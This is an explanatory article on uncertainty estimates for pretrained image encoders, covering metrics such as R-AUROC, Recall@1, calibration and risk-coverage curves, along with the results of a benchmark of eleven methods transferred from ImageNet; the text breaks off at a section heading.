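# Transferable uncertainty estimates for pretrained representations, and their limits in detecting unfamiliar inputs

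## Pretrained representations and three questions about an unseen input

A transferable uncertainty estimate is a number that accompanies a pretrained model's description of an input and indicates how likely that description is to be wrong, even on datasets the model was not trained on. Most of the research so far concerns images. Most computer vision projects now start from a large model that someone else has trained on a broad collection of pictures. Such a model returns the same form of description for a hopelessly blurred picture as for a clear one, without marking it as doubtful.

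### Encoders and representations

A typical image classifier has two parts. The encoder, also called the backbone, turns an image x into a vector e(x) of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, known as the image's representation or embedding. A much smaller classifier c then turns this vector into an answer, such as the name of a species, so the whole model computes c(e(x)). Kirchhof's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, likens the space of these vectors to a mental map of animals, on which similar pictures lie close together.

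The encoder learns this map through training. One common method cuts two crops from the same photograph and adjusts the encoder until their vectors lie near each other and far from the vectors of other photographs. Another uses class labels to decide which pictures belong together. Either way, training the encoder takes most of the time and data, so people reuse it. They often keep it frozen, meaning its weights no longer change, and train only a small model on top. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 7 billion parameters, mostly on unlabelled images, and used that single frozen network for tasks as different as finding objects and outlining regions of an image.

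Suppose a nature reserve has a camera at a bird feeder and wants to sort the photographs by species. It downloads an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The encoder turns each photograph into a vector, and the reserve trains a small classifier on the vectors of a few hundred labelled photographs. ImageNet is the upstream data, and the feeder photographs are the downstream data. The reserve could later use the same vectors to train a classifier that tells young birds from adults, or to build a tool that finds similar photographs.

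This economy has a price. The classifier receives e(x) and nothing else, so if the encoder gives a wren and a dunnock the same vector, no classifier on top can tell them apart. Information theory states the general rule as the data-processing inequality. Write Y for the true label, ŷ for the prediction, and I(A; B) for the mutual information of A and B, the amount that one reveals about the other. Then

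I(Y; ŷ) ≤ I(Y; e(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Later processing cannot restore information about the species that the encoder loses. Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* that more labelled downstream data may not help when the representation is unreliable.

*URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a benchmark for uncertainty-aware representation learning, goes further and claims that a wrong embedding makes the prediction in any downstream task wrong. Taken literally, this is too strong. A wren misplaced among dunnocks is still among small brown birds, so a classifier that only has to separate birds from squirrels will get it right. The inequality limits how well downstream models can perform, and how much that limit matters depends on the task. Park and colleagues adopt a definition that allows for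 this, in which an input's representation is reliable to the extent that models built on it predict accurately for that input, on average across a range of tasks.

### Nearest neighbours and Recall@1

A vector in a representation can be right or wrong only in its position relative to the others. Rotating the whole space changes every vector but preserves all the distances, and a classifier trained on the rotated vectors does equally well. There is therefore no list of correct vectors to check a representation against.

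The usual test therefore looks at neighbours. Compute the representation of every picture in a labelled dataset. For each picture, find the other picture whose vector is most similar, typically the one at the smallest angle. Then check whether the two carry the same class label. The share of pictures that pass is called Recall@1:

R@1 = (number of pictures whose nearest neighbour has the same label) / (number of pictures).

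If seven of ten feeder photographs have a nearest neighbour of their own species, Recall@1 is 0.7. Recall@1 uses the labels only to check the neighbours and requires no trained classifier, so the species may all be new to the encoder. Using a pretrained model's output on a new dataset without training on that dataset is called zero-shot transfer. Researchers often test it on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

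Recall@1 is a coarse measure for a single picture. A well-placed wren fails if its nearest neighbour happens to be a misplaced dunnock, and a species with only one photograph in the dataset can never pass. The source of the pictures also matters. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) compares frozen encoders by, among other things, nearest-neighbour classification on ImageNet, but its own encoder was trained partly on ImageNet. A good score there shows that the encoder organizes familiar data well, but not that its representations transfer.

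### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An encoder can place a photograph beside the wrong neighbour because the picture contains too little information. Kirchhof gives the example of an ImageNet photograph of a penguin that could as well show a seal or a beaver. A human expert could only place it tentatively among the aquatic animals, but an ordinary encoder assigns it one exact point. Uncertainty that comes from this lack of information is called aleatoric. Blur, tight cropping, poor light and sensor noise can all cause it. It is common even in curated data. Kirchhof cites a study by Beyer and colleagues (2020) in which people disagreed about the class of 29.9% of ImageNet images.

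The other cause lies with the model. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one picture of a cat. It fails on many clear pictures of cats, and training it on more cats would fix this. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge. A photograph's epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, while its blur is the same for every model. The two kinds of uncertainty together make up predictive uncertainty, the overall risk that the output is wrong.

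The textbook rule is that more training data removes epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. This rule works for the blurred penguin and the missing cats, but *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two uncertainties together, notes that measuring an additional feature can also reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, two warblers may be indistinguishable in a photograph but easy to separate with a recording of their song. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is clear only within a given model of the situation, because a coin toss is random to an onlooker but fairly predictable to anyone who knows the coin's full physical state.

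The rule can also fail in the other direction. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which an unknown binary fact fully determines the answer, but data from the setting in which the model will operate never reveal that fact. The answer is not random, so the uncertainty is not aleatoric. Yet no amount of such data reduces it below log 2, the uncertainty of a fair coin, while one observation of a different kind removes it entirely. As a rough parallel, one winter photograph of a bird can show whether its plumage changes in winter, which no number of summer photographs can do.

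Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025), which argues for rethinking uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a case where only two candidate models remain, each completely certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many plausible models are left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is contradictory and proposes to replace it. The two terms are still useful for a frozen encoder that receives only pixels, because they separate a fault in the photograph from a gap in the training, though not every doubtful case will necessarily fit neatly under one of them.

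### AUROC

An uncertainty score u(x) is a single number that should be higher when the representation or prediction for x is more likely to be wrong. Its scale is arbitrary and might run from 0 to 1 or from −40 to 3,000, so the natural test is whether it ranks inputs correctly. The standard measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case has a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. The evaluator chooses which cases count as positive.

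Among the ten feeder photographs, the three with a wrong nearest neighbour are the positives and the other seven are the negatives, which makes 21 positive-negative pairs. The AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the positive has the higher uncertainty score, with ties counting half. If the positive scores higher in 18 pairs and lower in the other three, the AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86. A perfect ordering gives 1. A score that is the same for every photograph gives 0.5, as does a random score on average. AUROC is short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives above a threshold against the share of negatives above it as the threshold varies. The area under this curve equals the fraction computed from the pairs.

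The AUROC is called R-AUROC when the positive cases are wrong neighbours. The same formula measures how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs when the positive cases are photographs from a different dataset. An AUROC of 0.86 therefore means little unless the reader knows what the positive cases were.

### Three questions about one photograph

The reserve might ask three questions about a new photograph from the feeder. The first is whether the reserve can trust the photograph's representation. The second is whether the photograph is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a different distribution than some reference set, usually the training data. The third is whether the photograph is an anomaly, meaning it departs from a given set of normal examples in a way that matters to the reserve.

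The literature often confuses the last two questions. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) observes that some studies use "anomaly", "novelty", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably, while others distinguish them. In its example, where horses are normal, a zebra is an anomaly but a new breed of horse is a novelty. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the tasks as related and stress that anomaly detection needs a clear definition of "normal" in advance. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) adds that anomaly detectors typically learn from normal examples alone, whereas OOD detection usually starts from a training set with labelled categories.

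In the feeder example, the reference set is the encoder's upstream data, and "normal" means any bird. Three photographs then each have a different set of answers to the three questions.

| Photograph | Can the representation be trusted? | Out-of-distribution relative to the upstream data? | Anomalous among birds at the feeder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, of a bird species absent from the upstream data | Probably | Yes | No |
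| Badly blurred, of a bird species common in the upstream data | No | No | No |
| Sharp, of a squirrel, with many squirrels in the upstream data | Yes | No | Yes |

The sharp photograph of the unknown species clearly shows beak, plumage and posture. An encoder that has learned to detect these features in other birds may well place it near other photographs of the same species, even without a label for that species. The blurred photograph shows a familiar species, but the encoder may still place it anywhere among the small brown birds.

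The "no" for the blurred bird in the middle column rests on the assumptions that the upstream data also contain blurred pictures and that the shift of interest is a change of class. Yang and colleagues call a change of class semantic shift, and a change in appearance alone covariate shift. A detector built to catch covariate shift could reasonably flag heavy blur. Likewise, if the reserve defined "normal" as a sharp picture of a bird, the blurred one would be an anomaly. The unknown species is hard for a detector to flag if the upstream data contain many similar birds. Such an input is called near-OOD, while an X-ray image would be far-OOD.

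A score for trust should be higher on the blurred bird than on the sharp stranger, and a score for unfamiliarity should be higher on the stranger, so no single score can do both for this pair. Kirchhof and colleagues make the same distinction between two kinds of benchmark. On OOD benchmarks, a score does well if it is generally higher on foreign data than on training data. Their benchmark uses only foreign data and tests whether the score sorts those inputs correctly. A score that is equally high on every foreign photograph could do very well on an OOD benchmark but would be useless on theirs.

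Intuitions about uncertainty from ordinary classifiers can be wrong for encoders. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network to classify handwritten digits, tested it on pictures of clothing, and found very low uncertainty for some garments. Those low uncertainties are mistakes, since no digit is the right answer for a shoe. An encoder doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of answers. It may place one shoe near another, and then low uncertainty about the representation is correct, however much shoes differ from the training data.

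### Why the score normally has to be trained again

The most familiar uncertainty score is one minus the probability the classifier gives its most likely class. If the reserve's classifier rates wren as the most likely species in a photograph, with a probability of 40%, the score is 0.6. This score depends on the classifier's list of species. If the reserve uses the encoder on a colony of seabirds, that list no longer applies, and the reserve has to collect labels and train a new classifier to get a comparable score. Other methods have different drawbacks. For example, an ensemble trains several networks and measures how much they disagree, so running it takes more compute with each added network.

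In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) attribute the limited practical use of uncertainty estimates to methods that are hard to implement and increase the computation needed to run a model. They propose making the estimates downloadable, as encoders already are, which would also save users from training them anew for each task. With a transferable uncertainty score, the reserve could set aside doubtful photographs or keep them out of search results before labelling any seabirds. Park and colleagues suggest that uncertainty estimates could also help compare pretrained models when privacy rules make it hard to share the downstream data.

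A pretrained score can rank photographs from more to less trustworthy, but it cannot be used to say that a given photograph has a 30% chance of being misclassified, because the number of classes and the measure of error depend on a task that is not yet known. The reserve would still need some labelled seabird photographs to estimate that probability.

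## Measuring uncertainty on datasets the model has never seen

A pretrained uncertainty score can rank photographs before anyone has chosen a downstream task, so a test of the score has to check that ranking. Until 2023, the available tests did this badly for unseen data. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks checked whether a score predicted a classifier's mistakes, which requires a classifier that knows the classes in the test data. Researchers could instead ask several people to label each picture and treat their disagreement as the true uncertainty, but Kirchhof objects that this requires new labels for every dataset. Another test, which needs no human labels, crops each picture and checks whether the score rises. A method designed around cropping can pass this test without being good at anything else, and one method already scored the cropped version higher 99%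 of the time.

The *URL* benchmark introduced R-AUROC (representation AUROC), which works on any dataset with class labels, even if the model has never seen those classes.

### How to compute R-AUROC

The metric needs a model that outputs both a representation e(x) and an uncertainty score u(x). The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on every picture in the dataset and store e(x) and u(x).
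2. For each picture, find the other picture with the most similar representation.
3. Mark the picture as right if the two have the same class label and as wrong if they don't.
4. Compute the AUROC of u(x), with the wrong pictures as the positive cases.

The first three steps compute Recall@1, so Kirchhof and colleagues could add R-AUROC to an existing benchmark in four lines of code. Only step 3 uses the class labels, and the model never receives them.

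Suppose the nature reserve tests a downloaded model on six photographs from its seabird colony.

| Photograph | u(x) | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Right |
| B | 0.2 | Right |
| C | 0.4 | Right |
| D | 0.5 | Wrong |
| E | 0.6 | Right |
| F | 0.9 | Wrong |

Recall@1 is 4/6, or about 0.67. Two wrong and four right photographs make eight pairs. F has a higher score than all four right photographs. D has a higher score than A, B and C, but a lower one than E. Seven of the eight pairs are in the correct order, so

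R-AUROC = 7/8 = 0.875.

Adding 100 to every score doesn't change their order, so the R-AUROC is still 0.875. A model that raises its uncertainty equally for every seabird, because it has never seen seabirds, therefore doesn't improve its R-AUROC.

*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) studies models that outline objects in images. On some unfamiliar datasets, uncertainty rose across most pixels. This lowered PAvPU, a metric that depends on a fixed threshold, even where the outlines were accurate. The AUROC for telling wrong pixels from right ones, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, averaged 0.809 over the unfamiliar datasets and stayed above 0.7 on datasets where PAvPU was low.

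R-AUROC has this advantage only if the whole dataset is unfamiliar. Suppose half the pictures in a dataset are familiar and 10% of those have a wrong neighbour, while the other half are unfamiliar and 50% of those have a wrong neighbour. An uncertainty score of 0 for every familiar picture and 1 for every unfamiliar one then has an R-AUROC of about 0.74, although it cannot rank the pictures within either half. Kirchhof and colleagues saw this effect when they mixed ImageNet with unseen datasets in equal parts. Most methods then ranked much as they did in a test of detecting foreign data.

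### Uncertainty as expected loss

Using wrong neighbours as the positive cases is motivated by decision theory. Following Lahlou and colleagues (2023), Kirchhof and colleagues treat uncertainty as the expected loss of a model's decision, where the loss measures how bad the decision is. If the model forecasts a number and the loss is the squared error, the expected loss of the best forecast is the variance. If it predicts a class and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of a mistake.

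An encoder's decision is the vector e(x). The benchmark takes the loss to be 1 if the nearest neighbour has a different label and 0 if it has the same one. The ideal score is then

u\*(x) = P(the nearest neighbour of x is wrong | x),

or any other score that ranks the pictures in the same order.

Even this ideal score usually has an R-AUROC below 1. Suppose half the pictures have a 20% chance of a wrong neighbour, the other half have a 60% chance, and the score equals these probabilities exactly. The R-AUROC is only about 0.71, because many pictures in the second half still get the right neighbour by chance. Some of this randomness is unavoidable, because u(x) depends only on x and the neighbour may itself be misplaced. The best methods in the first benchmark reached about 0.57, which looks less poor compared with a realistic maximum than with 1, although nobody knows the exact maximum for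 a given dataset.

The reserve may not care about neighbours if it only wants a classifier. Kirchhof and colleagues answer this objection with the data-processing inequality, from which they infer that greater uncertainty about e(x) means a greater loss in every downstream task. But mutual information is an average over all pictures, so a bound on it does not establish that relationship for any single picture.

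Their experiments give better support, since Recall@1 and classification accuracy were highly correlated across the models they trained. On the ImageNet classes, where an ordinary classifier is available for comparison, Kirchhof reports that R-AUROC was also highly correlated with the AUROC for detecting the classifier's mistakes. So for classification, wrong neighbours seem to be a good stand-in for wrong answers. This evidence is of little help for tasks such as estimating distances in a photograph.

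### Ranking and calibration

The main alternative to testing a ranking is to test calibration. A score is calibrated if, among the pictures to which it assigns a 30% chance of error, about 30% really are wrong. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins B₁, …, B_M by their stated confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps:

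ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where n is the number of predictions. Lower is better.

Nobody can calibrate a pretrained uncertainty score before the task is known. The same photograph of a tern might have a 40% chance of error if the task is to name the species and a 2% chance if the task is to tell birds from boats. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore accept uncalibrated scores in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* and train them only to rank pictures by uncertainty. Computing the ECE of such scores requires converting them first. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), which evaluates language models, rescales its scores to between 0 and 1 without changing their order.

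An uncertainty estimate can also have a perfect ECE without distinguishing errors from correct results. Two of the six seabird photographs are wrong, so an estimate that assigns each one an error probability of 1/3 is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of 0. Its R-AUROC is only 0.5 because all six scores are the same.

ECE has other defects that affect comparisons between models. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, explain that ECE is a biased estimate of the true calibration error and that the bias can differ between models. They also tested a refined version of ECE and found that its ranking of methods changed with the number of bins.

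Two classifiers can score the same on one kind of metric and differently on the other. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) simulates two classifiers that make identical predictions on 10,000 cases, but the second's confidence scores are shifted copies of the first's. Their ECE differs, while their AUROC for detecting mistakes is the same. The two classifiers are therefore equally useful for setting aside doubtful cases, once the threshold is adjusted, but not for telling a patient the probability of a mistake.

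### Agreement with human annotators

Kirchhof and colleagues also checked whether R-AUROC agrees with a more direct measure of uncertainty. They used five further datasets from a collection by Schmarje and colleagues (2022), including one of small everyday images, one of pigs and one of turkeys. Several people had labelled each picture, around 50 per picture in the case of the everyday images. From these labels one can compute the entropy

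h(x) = −Σ_y p(y | x) log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the share of people who chose class y. It is zero if everyone agrees and highest if the votes are spread evenly.

They measured each model's agreement with human uncertainty as the rank correlation between u(x) and h(x) over the pictures. Across all the methods, architectures and training settings they had tried, this agreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the model's R-AUROC. Models with an R-AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level, showed almost no agreement with people.

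A second comparison measured how often each model gave the cropped version of a picture a higher uncertainty score than the original. The rank correlation between this rate and R-AUROC was 0.71.

These correlations are the best reason to trust R-AUROC on datasets without repeated human labels, because they suggest that choosing models by R-AUROC leads to much the same models as a costly annotation study would. However, there are fewer independent observations than trained models, since many of the models are variants of the same eleven methods.

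The datasets are also unusually ambiguous. Kirchhof notes that even the best real-world dataset in the collection, with only four classes, has a disagreement rate of 92.2%. Many of the encoder's errors on such pictures probably come from defects in the picture itself, which people notice too. But if a sharp photograph showed a species the encoder had never learned to tell apart, an ornithologist would have no doubts, and a score that correctly warned of a wrong neighbour would disagree with that judgment.

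### Which labels count as the same

R-AUROC in its basic form needs exactly one class label per image. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest a version without labels, which counts a crop of an image as correct if its nearest neighbour comes from the same image. They did not use this version in the benchmark, and it would test something easier than telling species apart.

A satellite image often shows several kinds of land, so Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, replace the yes-or-no comparison of labels with several alternatives. If an image shows a forest and a river, and its nearest neighbour shows a forest and a town, the lenient rule counts the neighbour as right because the two images share at least one class. The strict rule counts it as wrong because it lacks the river. A third rule uses the proportion of matching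 classes, here one half. For datasets with a label for every pixel, they also compare the images patch by patch, or compare how much of each class the two images contain.

AUROC cannot handle an outcome of one half, so Kondylatos and colleagues use the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA), which generalizes AUROC to graded outcomes. CPA equals AUROC when there are only two possible outcomes. They warn that both measures are harder to interpret when there are very few errors to rank, as happened with the lenient rule, which nearly every image passed. The same applies to R-AUROC on an easy dataset. If one image in 1,000 has a wrong neighbour, the whole result depends on where that image falls in the ranking.

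The R-AUROC also depends on how finely the labels divide the classes, even when the model's representations and scores stay the same. Suppose photograph D shows a common tern, and its nearest neighbour is an Arctic tern, which looks very similar. If the labels distinguish only terns from gulls, D now counts as correct. F is the only remaining error and has the highest score, so the R-AUROC rises from 0.875 to 1. If F were the common tern instead, with an Arctic tern as its nearest neighbour, the coarser labels would leave D as the only error. D scores higher than three of the other five photographs, so the R-AUROC would fall to 0.6.

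Kirchhof and colleagues' uncertainty score in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* transferred well to eleven of twelve unseen datasets. They name SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, as a dataset whose fine distinctions make the task hard. A pretrained score can reflect how clearly a photograph shows its contents, but it can't account for the fact that only the digit will matter. A result on one dataset therefore depends on both the score and that dataset's choice of labels.

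### Each encoder has its own errors

If a better encoder places photograph F correctly while all six scores stay the same, Recall@1 rises from 4/6 to 5/6. D is again the only error, so the R-AUROC falls from 0.875 to 0.6. Someone looking only at R-AUROC would conclude that the model had become worse.

Ashukha and colleagues generally object to comparing the AUROCs of uncertainty scores across models, because each classifier makes different mistakes and so each score is tested on a different problem. They make an exception for most tests of detecting foreign data, where the foreign images are the positive cases for every model.

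In *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) take nearly the opposite position. They compared 484 ImageNet classifiers of very different accuracy and preferred AUROC because it separates the quality of the ranking from accuracy. They argue that a developer using a metric that depends on both cannot tell whether an improvement came from better predictions or from a better uncertainty score.

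For representations, freezing the encoder removes much of the disagreement. Two uncertainty scores built on the same frozen encoder are evaluated on the same neighbours and the same errors, so their R-AUROCs are directly comparable. If a method also changes the encoder, as most methods in the *URL* benchmark do, a difference in R-AUROC can come from the score or from the set of errors, and Ashukha and colleagues' objection applies.

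R-AUROC has to be read alongside Recall@1, because an encoder that finds the right neighbour for only one picture in ten could still have an R-AUROC of 1 if its uncertainty scores were lower for that tenth than for all the other pictures. Kirchhof and colleagues report both metrics, and they excluded models with a Recall@1 below 0.1 when choosing the best training settings. For most of the methods they tested, settings that improved one metric tended to worsen the other.

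Accurate predictions do not guarantee a good uncertainty ranking either. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the most accurate of four baseline methods had an accuracy of 0.767, but its uncertainty score detected its mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.584.

### Risk-coverage curves and other summaries

Several metrics combine accuracy and ranking in one number. Most are based on rejecting doubtful cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the user accepts, and risk is the share of accepted cases that the model gets wrong. If the reserve accepts its three least uncertain seabird photographs, the risk is 0. With four it is 1/4, with five 1/5, and with all six 1/3. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under this curve (AURC) is better. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of language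 models that process audio, reports both the AUROC and a version of the AURC that uses accuracy instead of risk, on the grounds that the latter better reflects practical usefulness.

Kondylatos and colleagues use the same idea to test a pretrained score on a real task. In their discard test, they train a separate model for the downstream task, remove the pictures with the highest pretrained uncertainty step by step, and check whether the average loss on the remaining pictures falls. This requires training a model for each task, but it doesn't assume that wrong neighbours indicate wrong answers.

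An example from Galil and colleagues shows how far the summaries can differ. Model A predicts the direction of share prices with 95% accuracy, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who acts only on B's predictions with 0.6 confidence never loses, while every investment based on A carries a 5% risk of loss. The metric values below are calculated from this description, and the last row uses a metric from a later paper.

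| Metric | Model A | Model B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.40 | A |
| AUROC for mistakes | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.18 | A |

Galil and colleagues found a similar conflict between two real ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

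AURC also gives too much weight to confident mistakes, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. If the most confident prediction is wrong, the curve starts at 100% risk, and the mistake keeps the risk high while few cases have been accepted. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they found a method that was more accurate and better at ranking than its rival but had a worse AURC because of a few confident mistakes on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

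Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all cases instead of the number of accepted ones, and averages the result over all levels of coverage. For right-or-wrong outcomes it depends only on the accuracy and the AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)².

With Recall@1 as the accuracy and R-AUROC as the AUROC, the original seabird encoder has an AUGRC of about 0.083, and the better encoder, which placed F correctly, has about 0.069. Lower AUGRC is better, so the score improves with the better encoder, whereas R-AUROC alone got worse. In practice, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scoring methods on five of six datasets.

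To remove the influence of accuracy, the clinical text study subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking with the same number of mistakes. Galil et al. and Traub et al. both report that the remainder, called excess AURC, still depends on accuracy.

Other researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). The curve plots the share of flagged cases that are positive against the share of positive cases found. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) recommends AUPR when one outcome is much rarer than the other. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses it as the main metric and describes a method whose AUROC looked inflated compared with its accuracy and AUPR. But *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that when mistakes are the positive cases, AUPR can rise simply because a model makes more mistakes. For example, a random score has an expected AUPR of roughly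 1/3 on a large dataset where one third of the neighbours are wrong and roughly 2/3 on one where two thirds are wrong, while its expected AUROC is 0.5 on both.

A user with a specific requirement can avoid most of these choices. If the reserve has enough staff to check 20% of its photographs by hand, it can label a sample and measure the risk at 80% coverage. R-AUROC is meant for an earlier stage, when someone has to choose a pretrained model without knowing who will use it or for what.

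## Results of eleven methods moved from ImageNet to unseen datasets

Kirchhof and colleagues introduced R-AUROC and, in the same paper, used it for a first large test. They trained eleven methods on ImageNet and measured how well the methods' uncertainty scores ranked photographs of birds, cars and online products from unseen datasets. The best scores were modestly better than chance, and some of the most familiar methods did not transfer at all.

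### The protocol

Kirchhof and colleagues trained each of the eleven methods on ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, using two encoders, for 22 combinations. One encoder, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which builds its description of a picture from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The other, ViT-Medium, is a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to each other. They started both encoders from weights already trained on ImageNet and trained them for another 32 passes through the data.

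The downstream data came from three datasets often used to test representations. *CouCE* (2026), a paper on representation learning, lists 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011, 16,185 photographs of 196 car models in Cars-196, and 120,053 pictures of 22,634 products in Stanford Online Products (SOP). By convention, the first half of the classes in each dataset is for training and the second half is for testing. The benchmark results come only from the second half, which contains 100 bird species, 98 car models and 11,316 products, with about five pictures per product.

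Kirchhof and colleagues gave each method ten tuning runs, in which an automatic search varied the learning rate and other settings. They then repeated the best setting with three random seeds and averaged the R-AUROC over the seeds and the three datasets. The experiments took 3.2 years of GPU time in total.

### The eleven methods

| Family | Methods | Source of the uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
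| Baselines | Cross-entropy, InfoNCE | Entropy of the predicted ImageNet classes (cross-entropy) or length of the representation vector (InfoNCE) |
| Probabilistic representations | MCInfoNCE, ELK, nivMF, HIB, HET-XL | Spread of a distribution around the vector; HET-XL can also use class entropy |
| Direct estimates | Loss prediction, SNGP | Predicted size of the classifier's loss (loss prediction) or class entropy adjusted for unfamiliar features (SNGP) |
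| Ensembles | Deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout | Entropy or disagreement of several predictions |

Class entropy, the simplest of these scores, is the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities. It is log 2, or about 0.69, when the probability is split evenly between two classes, and about 6.9 when it is spread evenly over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The score needs no extra training, but it only measures uncertainty among ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-1k has a single class for pelicans, so a classifier can give that class a probability near 1 even when the encoder fails to distinguish two pelican species.

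A deep ensemble, as Park and colleagues describe it, consists of M networks trained from different random starting weights. The user averages their predicted probabilities:

p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x).

The entropy of this average can serve as the uncertainty score. Another option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions and so leaves only their disagreement:

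JSD(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

Suppose one network is certain that a photograph shows a wren and another is certain that it shows a dunnock. The entropy and the divergence are then both log 2. If both networks instead give each species a probability of one half, the entropy is still log 2, but the divergence is 0 because they agree.

This comparison works for classifiers because the label "wren" has the same meaning in every classifier. Park and colleagues point out that vectors from different encoders can differ and still lead to the same downstream predictions, so the comparison does not work for them.

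Kirchhof and colleagues compared class probabilities from ten classifiers attached to one shared encoder, rather than from ten separately trained networks, to save computation. All ten classifiers receive the same embedding e(x), so they may well agree on the wrong answer when the encoder places an image wrongly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained encoders.

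Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also leaves it on after training and runs each picture through the network several times, ten in this experiment, to get slightly different predictions. This raised the time per picture on ResNet-50 from 3.7 to 13.1 milliseconds. The other methods added at most 0.1 milliseconds on the same hardware.

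SNGP stands for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. It replaces the classifier's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a variance as well as a value. The variance is

σ²(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (I + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x),

where φ(x) is a list of features computed from the representation and Φ collects the same features for all training pictures. It is small when many training pictures have similar features. With a single feature that equals 1 for the new picture and for 99 training pictures, the variance is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. With no training pictures it would be 1. A larger variance flattens the class probabilities and so raises their entropy, which is the final score. Spectral normalization, the other part of the method, limits the weights in each layer so that very different inputs keep different representations. Kirchhof and colleagues left it to the tuning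 search whether to use it.

### Best scores and the reference of 0.68

MCInfoNCE had the highest average R-AUROC at 0.569, followed by loss prediction at 0.568, a difference far too small to choose between them. Guessing would score 0.5. Loss prediction also had an average Recall@1 of 0.53, close to the highest, nivMF's 0.57. Kirchhof notes in the thesis that MCInfoNCE did well on ResNet-50 but not on ViT-Medium. ELK gave decent scores on both encoders.

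The uncertainty estimates from the ensembles and the two baselines failed to transfer. The cross-entropy baseline still learned good representations. When Kirchhof and colleagues tuned every method for Recall@1 instead, it was among the best two on both encoders. A user who chose it for its representations would have received a nearly useless uncertainty score.

A ResNet-50 trained on the downstream test classes themselves served as a reference for how much improvement was still possible. It was trained on half of the test pictures and evaluated on the other half, and its class entropy had an R-AUROC of 0.68. The best transferred score covered a little under two fifths of the distance from chance to this reference. The gap in Recall@1 was much smaller, with 0.48 for the best pretrained ResNet-50 and 0.54 for the reference model.

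The figure of 0.68 is a reference that a new method with a different encoder could exceed without contradicting the experiment. Kirchhof calls it a "loose bound" because a transferred score has to work without knowing the classes, and a transferred method cannot use a different uncertainty estimator for each dataset. These differences favour the reference, but it is weak in other respects. It uses plain class entropy, which a better score might beat even with the same training, and on the products dataset it had only two or three training pictures per product. It also makes its own errors, so its score is tested on a different ranking problem from the others.

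### Good scores on ImageNet did not predict good scores elsewhere

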